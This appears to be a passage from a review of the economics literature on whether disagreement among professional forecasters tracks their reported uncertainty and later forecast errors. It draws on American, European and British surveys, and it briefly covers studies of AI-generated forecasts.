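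Slopes from different studies are often in different units. If the common-shock variance C is constant, the expected slope is 1 when researchers use variances. Many use standard deviations instead, which makes the expected slope √D/√U, or 0.54 with the averages that Lahiri and Sheng found for American GDP forecasts.

Successive rounds also overlap. Year-ahead forecasts made three months apart have nine months in common, so fifty rounds contain much less information than fifty independent observations would. Researchers widen their standard errors to allow for this, but the samples remain small.

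### Mixed results from the American survey

The earliest evidence for the proxy came from the Livingston survey, a twice-yearly poll of economists. The survey had no histograms, so William Bomberger and William Frazer compared forecasters' disagreement about inflation with a weighted average of their past errors. In 1981 they reported an r² of 0.77. Zarnowitz and Lambros considered this suggestive but inconclusive. Past errors are only one source of uncertainty, and forecasters also respond to new data and expected policy changes. The survey's errors were also correlated from one round to the next, which could account for much of the association.

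Bomberger defended disagreement again in 1996, using a statistical model in which the variance of forecast errors changes over time. Two years later, Robert Rich and J. S. Butler criticized his method over the problem of overlapping forecasts. Nobody knows the error of a year-ahead forecast until the year is over, so such a model can use only errors at least a year old. Neither side could use forecasters' own statements of confidence to settle the dispute.

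Zarnowitz and Lambros could compare disagreement with the uncertainty forecasters reported, because the American survey included histograms. They used the 80 forecasters who had answered at least 12 of the 51 rounds up to mid-1981, and regressed the average standard deviation of the histograms on the standard deviation of the point forecasts. With four horizons combined, the slope was 0.21 for growth in national output at current prices (r² 0.49) and 0.18 for inflation (r² 0.26), so disagreement rose and fell far more than reported uncertainty did. If C had been constant, the average levels of the two measures would imply slopes of about 0.83 and 0.64.

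Combining the horizons also makes disagreement look like a better proxy, because disagreement and uncertainty both tend to be larger in forecasts made earlier. When Zarnowitz and Lambros allowed each horizon its own average level, the slopes fell to 0.17 and 0.13, though both remained statistically significant. They also ran a separate regression for each variable at each horizon, each with only 10 to 13 annual observations. Four of those eight regressions had an r² of zero after adjustment for the small sample, and two had negative slopes. They called the evidence mixed, with some support for the common assumption, and asked for longer series.

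Giordani and Söderlind (2000), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, extended the inflation series to 1999. They used only first-quarter rounds, because the horizons of the other early histograms seemed unreliable, and dropped 1985, when 60% of the probability lay in the open bottom bin. They measured uncertainty by fitting a normal curve to each forecaster's histogram and taking the median standard deviation. The correlation between this measure and disagreement was 0.46 (R² = 0.21).

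Giordani and Söderlind nonetheless concluded that disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty, because they preferred to measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of the pooled distribution. Its correlation with disagreement was 0.85, but the pooled variance includes disagreement, so part of that correlation is between disagreement and itself. They preferred this measure because, in a simple model of investors with different beliefs, they showed that asset prices depend on an average of those beliefs, which is close to the pooled distribution. An economist explaining bond prices may therefore reasonably use 0.85, but the relevant correlation for the uncertainty that a typical forecaster reports is 0.46.

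### The dispute over fitted curves

Giordani and Söderlind published a journal version in 2003, and Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy challenged it in 2010. *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty* (Rich, Song and Tracy, 2012) restates their two objections, that normal curves fit many of the individual histograms badly and that Giordani and Söderlind measured disagreement from the histogram means instead of the point forecasts. Rich and Tracy used the point forecasts and measured uncertainty in two other ways, by subtracting disagreement from the pooled variance and by calculating entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecaster spreads probability over the bins. They found little evidence that disagreement was a useful proxy for uncertainty in the same American survey.

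The problem with normal curves is worst when a forecaster uses only two bins. Suppose someone puts a 50% probability on inflation of 1–2% and 50% on 2–3%. A normal curve centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 has 99.9% of its area in those bins, split equally. A curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 fits even better. The forecaster's reply can't be used to choose between these widths, although the first curve has 36 times the variance of the second. Gianna Boero, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis point out that several other studies have this problem.

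The problem could bias the correlation in either direction. If whether forecasters use two bins is random, the poor fits add noise to measured uncertainty and weaken its relationship with disagreement. If they use fewer bins in quiet years, when they also disagree less, the fitted curves are too narrow in those years and the relationship looks too strong. The 0.46 correlation is therefore less reliable, but not necessarily too high.

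Lahiri and Sheng, also in 2010, found the most favourable American results. Their slope for inflation was 0.43 in 1969–83 and 0.76 in 1984–2007, and their slope for GDP in the later period was 0.72. In their formula, a slope below 1 means that the variance of common shocks tended to fall when disagreement rose, although noise in measured disagreement also lowers the slope. The steeper slope for inflation after 1983, when the economy was calmer, fits their argument that disagreement is a better guide in stable periods.

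### Weak results in Europe

Boero, Smith and Wallis examined the Bank of England's survey in 2008 and found only a weak correlation between disagreement and reported uncertainty. The ECB's survey allows a cleaner test than the American one because its horizons have constant length and, in its first decade, its bins kept the same width. Rich and colleagues used its forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1999 to 2011, with an average of 44 to 51 usable replies per quarter.

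They measured uncertainty and disagreement in two ways. The first method subtracted the variance of the point forecasts from the estimated variance of the pooled distribution to obtain average individual uncertainty, then took square roots. The second used the median of the individual interquartile ranges for uncertainty and the interquartile range of the point forecasts for disagreement. They then regressed the logarithm of uncertainty on disagreement, so a slope of 1 means that a rise of 0.1 percentage points in disagreement goes with a rise of about 10% in uncertainty. The table gives their results for the whole period and for the part through the second quarter of 2007, before the financial crisis.

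| Forecast | Measure | Slope, 1999–2011 | R², 1999–2011 | Correlation before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | Variance-based | 1.03 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | Interquartile range | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| Inflation, following year | Variance-based | 0.62 | 0.07 | −0.37 |
| Inflation, following year | Interquartile range | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| Growth, one year ahead | Variance-based | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
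| Growth, one year ahead | Interquartile range | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Growth, following year | Variance-based | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Growth, following year | Interquartile range | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

All eight slopes are positive over the whole period, but only three are statistically significant, and disagreement accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in uncertainty. Before the crisis, six of the eight correlations were negative. The results hardly changed when Rich and colleagues dropped the logarithm. Dividing uncertainty by the average forecast, as some earlier economists had recommended, raised the correlations but left them weak.

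Disagreement about inflation spiked during the recession and then returned to roughly its earlier range, but uncertainty kept rising through 2011. An economist who judged uncertainty only by the disagreement among point forecasts would have thought it had fallen.

Abel, Rich and colleagues (2016) published the final version under the same title, with data to the end of 2013 and unemployment added. They again concluded that disagreement was not a reliable proxy for uncertainty. Alexander Glas reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

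All these tests use averages over a panel, which might hide a relationship between one person's uncertainty and that person's distance from the others. Rich and Tracy looked for one in the ECB survey from 1999 to 2017 in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2018, published in a journal in 2021). They compared each forecaster's uncertainty with the average gap between that forecaster and everyone else, and with a version of the gap that compares entire histograms. The relationship was too small to matter economically, both before and after the financial crisis.

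One reason is that individual uncertainty depends heavily on the forecaster, since some always report wider histograms than others, while individual disagreement depends more on the date. This is consistent with the American data, in which Giordani and Söderlind found an average correlation of 0.02 across the years between forecasters' distance from the median and their uncertainty.

### A re-estimation that favours disagreement

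*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) seems at first to overturn the ECB results. It uses the same sample that Abel and colleagues used for inflation one year ahead, and regresses uncertainty on both disagreement and the average inflation forecast. The slope was statistically significant for disagreement (0.492, standard error 0.205) but not for the average forecast (0.105, standard error 0.067).

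Vansteenberghe was mainly testing whether uncertainty rises with the level of expected inflation. Abel and colleagues had found that it does not, and he repeated their test and confirmed the result for 1999–2013. He added disagreement as a second explanatory variable, so his coefficient of 0.492 describes how uncertainty moves with disagreement when expected inflation is held constant. Researchers who use disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty do not hold any other variable constant.

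The estimate is also less surprising than it looks, because it roughly matches the slope in the earlier study. There too, one-year inflation forecasts with the variance-based measure gave the ECB survey's most favourable result, a slope of 1.03 in logarithms. The fitted line gives an uncertainty of 0.40 when disagreement is 0.3 and 0.44 when disagreement is 0.4, which is a slope of about 0.4 in Vansteenberghe's units. Rich and colleagues rejected the proxy because of the low R², and a significant slope does not address that objection.

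When Vansteenberghe extended the data to the second quarter of 2026, the slope on disagreement rose to 0.564, with a standard error of 0.111, and expected inflation became significant as well. Together they accounted for 70% of the variation in uncertainty. Expected inflation alone accounted for 51%, so disagreement added 19 percentage points. This is stronger support for the proxy than anything in the earlier ECB data, but the extension includes the inflation surge of 2021–23, when forecasts were concentrated in the open top bin. Vansteenberghe prefers to place the probability in that bin at 7.81% inflation. In a regression without disagreement, the slope on expected inflation fell from 0.299 to 0.102 with the narrower bin that Abel and colleagues used. He reports no such check for the slope on disagreement.

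### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between the American and European results probably comes from inflation itself. In Giordani and Söderlind's data, which include the high inflation of the 1970s, disagreement and individual uncertainty were both higher when the panel forecast higher inflation (correlations of 0.61 and 0.53). We calculate from these figures that holding the inflation forecast constant reduces the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty from 0.46 to about 0.20, which can't be distinguished from zero with only 30 annual observations.

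That common cause was almost absent from the early ECB data. According to Vansteenberghe, the average one-year forecast exceeded 2% in only 6 of the 60 rounds from 1999 to 2013, and never by more than 0.39 percentage points. If disagreement tracked uncertainty in the 1970s because inflation drove both, it would fail as a proxy when prices were stable. But inflation cannot be the whole explanation, because disagreement kept its slope in the ECB data when Vansteenberghe held expected inflation constant.

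The two measures can also respond differently to the same news. In American forecasts of core inflation made since the Federal Reserve announced its 2% goal in 2012, Vansteenberghe finds that disagreement increases when expected inflation moves away from 2% in either direction, but individual uncertainty increases only when expected inflation moves above 2%.

Outliers matter most for the method that calculates uncertainty by subtracting disagreement. In the second quarter of 2003, one ECB panelist forecast inflation of −1.0% at the longer horizon, while the others all forecast between 1.25 and 2.5%. If 49 forecasters said 1.9% and one said −1.0%, that one reply would raise the variance of the point forecasts from zero to 0.17. The real outlier barely changed the curve that Rich and colleagues fitted to the pooled histogram, so when they subtracted the larger disagreement, calculated uncertainty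 fell. This creates a negative correlation between disagreement and uncertainty that doesn't reflect what forecasters believed. Rich and colleagues dropped that observation, but smaller errors of this kind could remain in other rounds. Such errors cannot explain all the negative correlations before the crisis, because the correlations for inflation were more strongly negative with interquartile ranges, which involve no subtraction.

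Two reasonable measures of spread can differ even without outliers. Giordani and Söderlind compared two measures of disagreement in the same panel, the ordinary variance of the forecasters' means and the square of the quasi-standard deviation. The first averaged 0.66 and the second 0.35. Their correlation was 0.81, so each could account for only about two-thirds of the variation in the other. Giordani and Söderlind suspected that the ordinary formula was the reason Zarnowitz and Lambros had found such large swings in disagreement.

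Small panels add noise to any of these measures. The American panel shrank to 14 forecasters in 1990. If forecasts follow a normal curve, the variance calculated from 14 of them has a standard error of 39% of its true value, compared with 23% for a panel of 40. This noise pulls the estimated slope towards zero and lowers R². Some of the weak results may therefore understate how closely uncertainty tracks disagreement in a very large panel, but a researcher with a small panel would still have a noisy measure.

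The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement tracks reported uncertainty more closely for output or for inflation. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a closer relationship for output. In the ECB data, the relationship is closer for inflation with the variance-based measure, but closer for output growth with the interquartile range.

### Calm periods and crises

Lahiri and Sheng expect disagreement to track uncertainty best when the economy is calm. In a 2015 paper, Boero, Smith and Wallis found nearly the opposite. They had found only a weak correlation between disagreement and uncertainty in 2008, but it became strongly positive when they extended the Bank of England data to include the financial crisis. Rich and Tracy explain that this was mainly because of observations from the onset of the crisis. Boero, Smith and Wallis concluded that disagreement is useful when it moves a great deal, but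 that its small quarterly movements are not very informative.

Some of the conflict comes from comparing slopes with correlations. In a calm period C hardly changes, so the slope should be close to 1. But if neither disagreement nor uncertainty moves much, measurement noise dominates and the correlation is low. A crisis can raise both at once by far more than the noise. Suppose disagreement and uncertainty are uncorrelated over 20 quarters, and in the next quarter both jump by five times their usual standard deviation. Adding that quarter raises the correlation from 0 to 0.54.

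This does not fully reconcile the two findings. Lahiri and Sheng expected the proxy to fail when the volatility of common shocks changes, and that volatility surely changed in 2008. Disagreement was still a good proxy in the British data because it happened to jump at the same time, which the formula does not guarantee.

The ECB data give Lahiri and Sheng little support, because the correlations were mostly negative in the calm years before mid-2007 and higher once the crisis years were included. The histograms for growth one year ahead are unreliable at the worst moment of the crisis, though. In the first quarter of 2009, forecasters put more than 60% of their probability in the open bottom bin, which made their histograms look narrow just as disagreement spiked, so Rich and colleagues had to exclude that round. The inflation surge of 2021–23 looks more like the British case. Vansteenberghe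 estimates that at its peak the average individual variance was 1.9 higher than forecasters would have expected from past experience. The share of ECB panelists whose longer-term inflation forecast was 2.2% or more rose from 4% in calm times to 35%, so forecasters who had been bunched near the target moved apart.

A large jump in disagreement is therefore reasonable evidence that uncertainty has risen, but low or steady disagreement is much weaker evidence that uncertainty is low, as the years after 2009 showed. Rich and colleagues add that a proxy should work over the whole sample, because a relationship that holds only in some periods helps little if you can't tell which kind of period you are in.

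### Shorter and longer horizons

In Zarnowitz and Lambros's figures for inflation in 1969–81, disagreement makes up more of total uncertainty as the horizon lengthens, whereas the theory of common shocks implies that it makes up less. The horizon in the table is the time from the survey to the end of the year being forecast, and both measures are average standard deviations in percentage points.

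| Horizon (quarters) | Disagreement | Uncertainty | Disagreement as a share of uncertainty | Slope | Adjusted r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 45% | −0.08 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 55% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 76% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 81% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

For output at current prices, disagreement rose from 48% of reported uncertainty at the shortest horizon to 116% at the longest. Forecasters come to agree as the year goes on because the figures already published determine more of the annual result. Their histograms should narrow for the same reason, but they barely did, perhaps partly because the bins are coarse. A forecaster who splits the probability evenly between two adjacent one-point bins has a standard deviation of 0.58, however sure they are that the outcome will be close to the bins' shared boundary. The lack of any relationship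 at 1.5 quarters may therefore reflect the questionnaire more than the forecasters' beliefs.

These horizons are all too short to show what happens when unforeseen shocks accumulate over several years. In the ECB data, Rich and colleagues found that forecasters were more uncertain about inflation and growth in the second year ahead than in the first. The relationship between uncertainty and disagreement was not consistently stronger at either horizon. In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, Binder, McElroy and Sheng extend the measurements to five years. They model forecasters who receive both public and private information, and calculate individual uncertainty and disagreement separately at each horizon. Separate calculations are necessary because the correlation at one year is no guide to the correlation at five.

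### Manski's objection

The econometrician Charles Manski objects on logical grounds to using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, however closely the two are correlated. In a 2009 paper with Joseph Engelberg and Jared Williams, he argued that a point forecast does not show how sure the forecaster is, and that collecting more point forecasts does not either. Forecasters with identical beliefs may all give the same number however uncertain they are, or may give different numbers only because some report the mean and others the most likely value. Manski recommends asking forecasters for probabilities.

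Defenders of the proxy can accept all of this and reply that disagreement may still rise and fall with uncertainty, even though the two are different things. Giordani and Söderlind add that disagreement must reflect uncertainty of some kind. A patient who receives different diagnoses from two doctors, they argue, will be unsure however confident each doctor is. But the patient's uncertainty corresponds to the pooled distribution, while a forecaster's histogram records the kind of uncertainty each doctor has.

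The reply is stronger against the complaint about means and modes. Giordani and Söderlind avoided that problem by calculating disagreement from the histogram means, a choice that Rich and Tracy criticised. In the early American data, Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the panel's average point forecast closely followed the average of the histogram means, with an r² of at least 0.88 for every variable and horizon. Only about one in four regular forecasters gave a point forecast more than a percentage point away from their histogram mean in at least a fifth of their responses. When the ECB asked its panel in 2008, 75% said they reported the mean.

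The statistical defence still depends on the correlations, because an economist who uses disagreement in a survey without histograms has to assume that the relationship found elsewhere holds there too. For inflation, that relationship was moderately positive in the United States between 1969 and 1999 and negative in the euro area between 1999 and 2007. The economist cannot tell from such a survey which case it resembles.

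## Whether disagreement predicts later forecast errors

To learn whether disagreement predicts forecast errors, researchers have to compare it with the errors themselves, not just with the uncertainty panelists report in their histograms. A panelist who fills in a histogram is predicting the likely size of their own error, and that prediction can be wrong. Suppose a panel reports the same uncertainty every quarter out of habit, while its actual errors grow and shrink along with its disagreement. Disagreement would then have no correlation with reported uncertainty, but it would still predict the size of the errors very well. Disagreement could also follow reported uncertainty closely while neither had much to do with later errors.

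### How well forecasters judge their own uncertainty

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that 90% of outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals. Lahiri and Sheng found that the American panel's 90% intervals for four quarters ahead contained only 78% of inflation outcomes and 74% of GDP outcomes. If errors follow a normal curve centred on the forecast, the true standard deviation was larger than the reported one by about a third for inflation and nearly half for GDP.

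Whether forecasters are overconfident or underconfident depends on the horizon. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) cites work by the economist Michael Clements in which American panelists were overconfident at horizons of a year or more and underconfident at short ones. This fits the early American histograms, which barely narrowed as the year went on. Forecasters seem to give histograms of similar width however much of the year is left to predict. The paper also cites a 2015 study by Geoff Kenny and co-authors, which found that the ECB's panelists reported too little uncertainty.

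An older study seems to contradict this. In 1994 Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined the year-ahead inflation histograms of 33 regular members of the American panel from 1969 to 1993. He counted how many outcomes fell inside each forecaster's 90% intervals and tested whether the count was too low or too high to be due to chance. He found no significant miscalibration for 29 of the 33 and concluded that most of them judged their uncertainty well.

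McNees's test was unlikely to detect moderate overconfidence, however. The 33 forecasters supplied 394 histograms, or about 12 each. With 12 forecasts, someone whose 90% intervals contained only 78% of outcomes would fail the test about one time in ten. Four of the 33 failed, all for overconfidence, which is roughly the number to expect if Lahiri and Sheng's figure is right. McNees also counted 53 outcomes, 13% of the total, to which the forecaster had given zero probability, so the 90% intervals can't have contained more than 87% of outcomes.

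The pooled distribution did better than the individual histograms. It was well calibrated even at its outer limits, because in every survey at least one forecaster had put some probability on the range where inflation ended up. Pooling adds disagreement to the average individual variance, and here disagreement made up for the uncertainty that overconfident forecasters had left out. Disagreement can therefore contain information about future errors that the individual histograms lack.

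### Spread against later error

McNees also compared spread with error directly, using the Blue Chip survey, a private poll of US forecasters. He took the forecasts of real national output made each October for the following year, from 1978 to 1992, and correlated the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts with the absolute error of the consensus. The correlation was −0.19. He tried five other variables, including unemployment and housing starts, and the highest correlation was 0.19, for output at current prices. That correlation fell to −0.31 when he dropped one outlying forecast for 1982.

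The Blue Chip panel changes from year to year, which could hide a relationship between disagreement and error, so McNees repeated the test with 12 forecasters who had answered every survey. The correlation for real output rose to 0.31, or 0.17 without the recession year of 1982. These figures may still overstate how well disagreement predicts errors, because for this group McNees used the average of the individual errors instead of the error of the consensus. By Engle's identity, the average individual error already includes the panel's disagreement.

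None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with 15 annual observations, only a correlation above about 0.5 would be. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty might fall short of that, because the size of any one error depends heavily on luck. Suppose errors are normally distributed and their true standard deviation varies from year to year by about 30% of its average. The correlation between the true standard deviation and the absolute errors would then be only about 0.36, and it would take about 30 years of data to distinguish that from zero. The Blue Chip results are therefore weak evidence that spread is useless, though they give no reason to rely on it.

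In similar tests, reported uncertainty predicts forecast errors no better than disagreement does. McNees correlated each forecaster's reported uncertainty about inflation with the size of their errors. Most of the correlations were low and insignificant, and the highest was about 0.5. In the ECB survey, Rich and colleagues found no relationship over time between the panel's reported uncertainty and its accuracy. The weak link between disagreement and reported uncertainty is therefore only part of the problem, since neither predicts errors well.

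McNees suggested that forecasters may choose a point forecast first and think about the range around it separately. When he polled members of the American panel, two-thirds said their point forecast was the most likely value, which can stay the same even when extreme outcomes become more likely.

Rich and Tracy found a more robust relationship in the ECB survey from 1999 to 2014, but they studied a different question, whether a panelist's average gap from the others predicts that person's later error. Panelists further from the others were less accurate on inflation, growth and unemployment, and they revised their forecasts by more in the next round. Panelists who reported more uncertainty made point forecasts that were neither better nor worse than average.

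Rich and Tracy first removed everything the panelists in a given round had in common. Their result therefore shows that outliers tend to do worse than other panelists forecasting the same thing at the same time, but not that the whole panel does worse in rounds when its members disagree more. The result is also partly arithmetic, because an outlier beats the consensus only if the outcome lies on the outlier's side and far enough out. Most of the variation in accuracy was in the common part they removed, and came from the date of the forecast, since some years are hard for everyone to forecast.

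Two other tests compare rounds, and their results are more favorable to disagreement than McNees's were. In *Disagreement versus uncertainty*, Krueger and Nolte (2016) used the spread of American point forecasts to predict the whole distribution of outcomes, as if in real time. They found that the spread can help if the model is simple. A model with one adjustable parameter worked well, but more flexible models of the same data risked fitting noise.

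The other test is whether professional forecasters lose their advantage over a mechanical rule when they disagree. Doelp (2023), in *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the American panel with a model that predicts each variable from its own previous value. He covered nine variables at four horizons from 1985 to 2017 and scored the forecasts against four successive versions of the official data, which gave 144 tests. In 56 of them, the panel's accuracy relative to the model changed significantly with disagreement in the previous survey, and in nearly all of those it improved as disagreement rose.

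For current-quarter inflation, for instance, the panel forecast better than the model when the interquartile range of its forecasts exceeded about 0.33 percentage points. A likely reason is that disagreement rises when something unusual is happening. Disagreement about output growth jumps in recessions, when a rule that extrapolates from last quarter does especially badly and people who read the news have an advantage. Doelp's result does not mean that a divided panel is accurate, because the panel's own errors may well be larger at such times too.

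The results also vary by variable and period. Inflation in the GDP price index accounts for 14 of the 56 significant results, but it had none in the second half of the sample, from 2001 on. Real GDP growth had only one. The 144 tests are also far from independent, since scoring one set of forecasts against four versions of the same figure mostly repeats the same test.

Forecaster disagreement does not predict the direction of forecast errors, even if it predicts their size. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) sorts 124 quarters between 1994 and 2025 by how widely growth projections differed. Public measures of uncertainty were higher in the quarters with more disagreement, but the errors had the same sign whether disagreement was high or low. An index built from the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings did separate the quarters with negative errors from those with positive ones.

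### When the whole panel misses

Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that their errors will be small, because the same shocks can surprise many of them at once, as happened in the early 1970s. In 1973 the United States relaxed its wage and price controls, oil producers caused the first major oil shock, and commodity prices rose worldwide. Of McNees's 53 cases in which inflation landed outside a forecaster's entire histogram, 33 came in 1973 and 1974. If the misses had been spread evenly over the 25 years of his data, about four would have fallen in those two years.

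Forecasts of output growth were wrong together in the same way in 1985. Eight of the 11 regular forecasters whose growth histograms McNees could follow had assigned no probability to the range that contained actual growth, even though the survey's bins were then two percentage points wide.

These are common shocks in Lahiri and Sheng's formula, so they did not make the forecasts diverge. A possibility that everyone overlooks does not widen the histograms either. McNees wrote that "what you cannot conceive of cannot worry you," and thought many forecasters would defend their ranges by citing unstated assumptions, such as no war in the Middle East. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the histogram a forecast only for a world in which none of the excluded events occurs.

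Disagreement is more likely to signal a forecast error when forecasters partly foresee an event and know which question about it is still open. McNees gives the example of Ronald Reagan's income tax cuts, which analysts could see coming from the 1980 campaign onward and which became gradually more certain as Reagan won the election and the bill moved through Congress. Forecasters can reasonably disagree while the outcome of such a process is open, and their disagreement should shrink as it is settled.

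### How much averaging removes

Averaging reduces only the idiosyncratic errors, so researchers can measure the shared error by adding forecasters to the average one at a time and seeing where accuracy stops improving. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026) drew random groups of forecasters from the 1968 to 2023 rounds of the American survey, averaged each group's forecasts, and calculated the mean squared error for groups of different sizes.

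For large groups the squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for output growth and about 60% for inflation. A simple model in which every pair of forecasters has the same correlation between their errors reproduced the results almost perfectly. In the notation used earlier, the squared error of a group of k forecasters, relative to that of one forecaster, is

C/U + (D/U)/k,

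so the level at which the curve flattens out is the common shock's share of the total. The table applies the formula to the two limits that Diebold and colleagues found.

| Forecasters averaged | Growth: squared error relative to one forecaster | Inflation: squared error relative to one forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |
| 10 | 82% | 64% |
| 20 | 81% | 62% |
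| No limit | 80% | 60% |

Averaging five forecasts achieves 80% of the possible reduction in mean squared error, and averaging ten achieves 90%, however correlated the forecasters' errors are. Diebold and colleagues therefore conclude that a survey gains little from more than five to ten representative members. Compared with one economist, even an unlimited panel reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by only 11% for growth and 23% for inflation.

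Averaging helps more with inflation because forecasters disagree about it more. The more they disagree, the more accurate the consensus is relative to a randomly chosen member. But disagreement puts no upper limit on the error of the consensus, which comes almost entirely from shocks common to all forecasters once the panel has ten or more members. It also doesn't identify which members are worth following. Lahiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding by McNees that about a third of individual forecasts beat the consensus, though the forecasters who do so change from one occasion to the next.

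If this is right, two panels facing the same shocks should have about equally accurate consensus forecasts, even if forecasters disagree far more in one than in the other. Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, compared the professional panel's GDP forecasts with those of chief financial officers (CFOs). The CFOs disagreed with one another about three times as much as the professionals did and made larger individual errors, but their consensus was about as accurate.

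The formula for the error variance of a consensus, C + D/N, shows how this can happen. With Lahiri and Sheng's averages for GDP, it gave 0.89 for a panel of 40. If a second panel has three times the standard deviation, its D is nine times as large, at 3.33 instead of 0.37. With 400 members, though, its consensus would also have an error variance of 0.89.

Meyer and colleagues also drew random subgroups of CFOs within each quarter and found that the consensus error shrinks with group size, with an elasticity of −0.17. Doubling the group therefore reduces the error by about 11%, compared with 29% if errors were independent. They conclude that shared errors, rather than the number of respondents, ultimately limit the accuracy of the consensus.

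Close agreement among forecasts does not guarantee small errors. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model made economic forecasts while playing many personas. The interquartile range across personas was mostly below 0.001 percentage points, against 0.17 or more for human forecasters. Yet the model was only about as accurate as the humans, with identical average errors in seven of 16 comparisons, and its accuracy remained comparable for periods after its training data ended. The personas agreed because a single model produced all the answers.

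The average forecasts of CFOs, professional economists and artificial personas have errors of nearly the same size, even though the groups differ enormously in how much their members disagree. Differences in spread between groups are an even less reliable guide to their errors than changes in one group's spread over time.

### Hard questions and poor forecasts

Disagreement sometimes predicts error strongly, but even then the result can mislead. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, analysed forecasts from iPulse AI, the investment research company where he works. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models, grouped into seven investment "frameworks", predicted the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over roughly the next three months. The forecasts were made in four batches between April and July 2026, giving 928 outcomes. Ramdowar averaged the seven predictions for each asset,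 measured disagreement by their standard deviation, and divided each batch into quarters from least to most disagreement.

He then did the same for a forecast that the price will not change, which involves no judgment. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Disagreement | Average error of the AI forecast | Average error of "no change" | Past volatility, scaled to the forecast period |
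|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

In the first column of errors, the advisors' error doubles from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest. The error of the no-change forecast also doubles, even though that forecast can't depend on what the advisors think. The advisors disagreed most about assets whose prices move a lot, and such assets are hard for anyone to predict. Relative to the no-change forecast, the advisors' forecasts were no worse when they disagreed more.

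An investor could have learned most of this from how much each price had moved in the past, without consulting any advisors. Keeping only the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility reduced the average error from 15.15 points to 7.97, while keeping the quarter with the least disagreement reduced it to 10.31. When Ramdowar held volatility and a few other characteristics constant, disagreement had no detectable relationship with error. However, volatility's advantage over disagreement almost vanished when he left out the first of the four batches.

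Ramdowar acknowledges a more basic limitation of the study. Half of the averaged forecasts were for a price change of about 3% or less, so their errors had to be close to those of a no-change forecast. The test was therefore unlikely to show where the advisors had skill, if they had any. Overall, they did slightly worse than the no-change forecast. All ten configurations also used models from one family, and the four forecast periods overlapped.

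Spread can correlate with error either because experts forecast badly when they disagree or because they disagree about things that are hard to forecast. Only a comparison with some baseline can separate the two. The difference matters when deciding what to do about a divided panel, because replacing the experts will not help if the question is hard. For economic surveys, the nearest equivalent is Doelp's comparison of experts with a mechanical model, in which the experts did better relative to the model when they disagreed.

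The reason doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how large an error to expect. An investor who saw only the AI forecasts would have been right to expect larger errors where the advisors disagreed. But the investor is comparing 232 assets, some of which are always more volatile than others. Differences in difficulty between questions are much larger than the changes in a single question's difficulty from one quarter to the next, which may be why the relationship between disagreement and error looks so much stronger here than in the Blue Chip data.

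### Other measures of uncertainty in macroeconomics

Economists who study how uncertainty affects the economy have developed several alternatives to the spread of professional forecasts. Some still measure dispersion, but among businesses. In a 2013 paper, Rüdiger Bachmann, Steffen Elstner and Eric Sims used American and German business surveys and found that production and employment fall when uncertainty rises. But firms may give different answers simply because their circumstances differ. If one manufacturer has full order books and another is losing customers, their expectations will be far apart even if both are sure of them.

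In 2015, Kyle Jurado, Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng measured uncertainty by how hard the economy is to predict instead of by dispersion among forecasters. For each of many economic series, they estimated the expected squared error of the best available forecast and took its square root, then averaged the results across series. Their measure rises when the economy becomes harder to predict, but a large swing that the forecast anticipated does not raise it. According to Lahiri and colleagues, Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng argued that none of the popular proxies, whether disagreement, stock market volatility or newspaper coverage, is adequate on its own.

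A measure of this kind captures common shocks, which disagreement misses, but it depends on a statistical model of what was predictable. McNees had objected two decades earlier that such models can't reflect how a prospective policy change gradually becomes more certain. Rich and Tracy add that if predictability were the same as forecasters' uncertainty, reported uncertainty would predict errors and disagreement would not, but for point forecasts they found the reverse. That objection is weaker than it looks, because they compared panelists within the same round, while models of predictability describe changes over time. The earlier finding by Rich and colleagues that the ECB panel's uncertainty and accuracy do not move together is more relevant.

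Lahiri and Sheng use their formula to measure uncertainty by adding disagreement to the variance of common shocks. Disagreement is observable on the day of the survey, but they model the variance from past errors of the consensus forecast. For year-ahead forecasts, those errors are at least a year old, so the modelled variance is most likely to be out of date just after conditions change.

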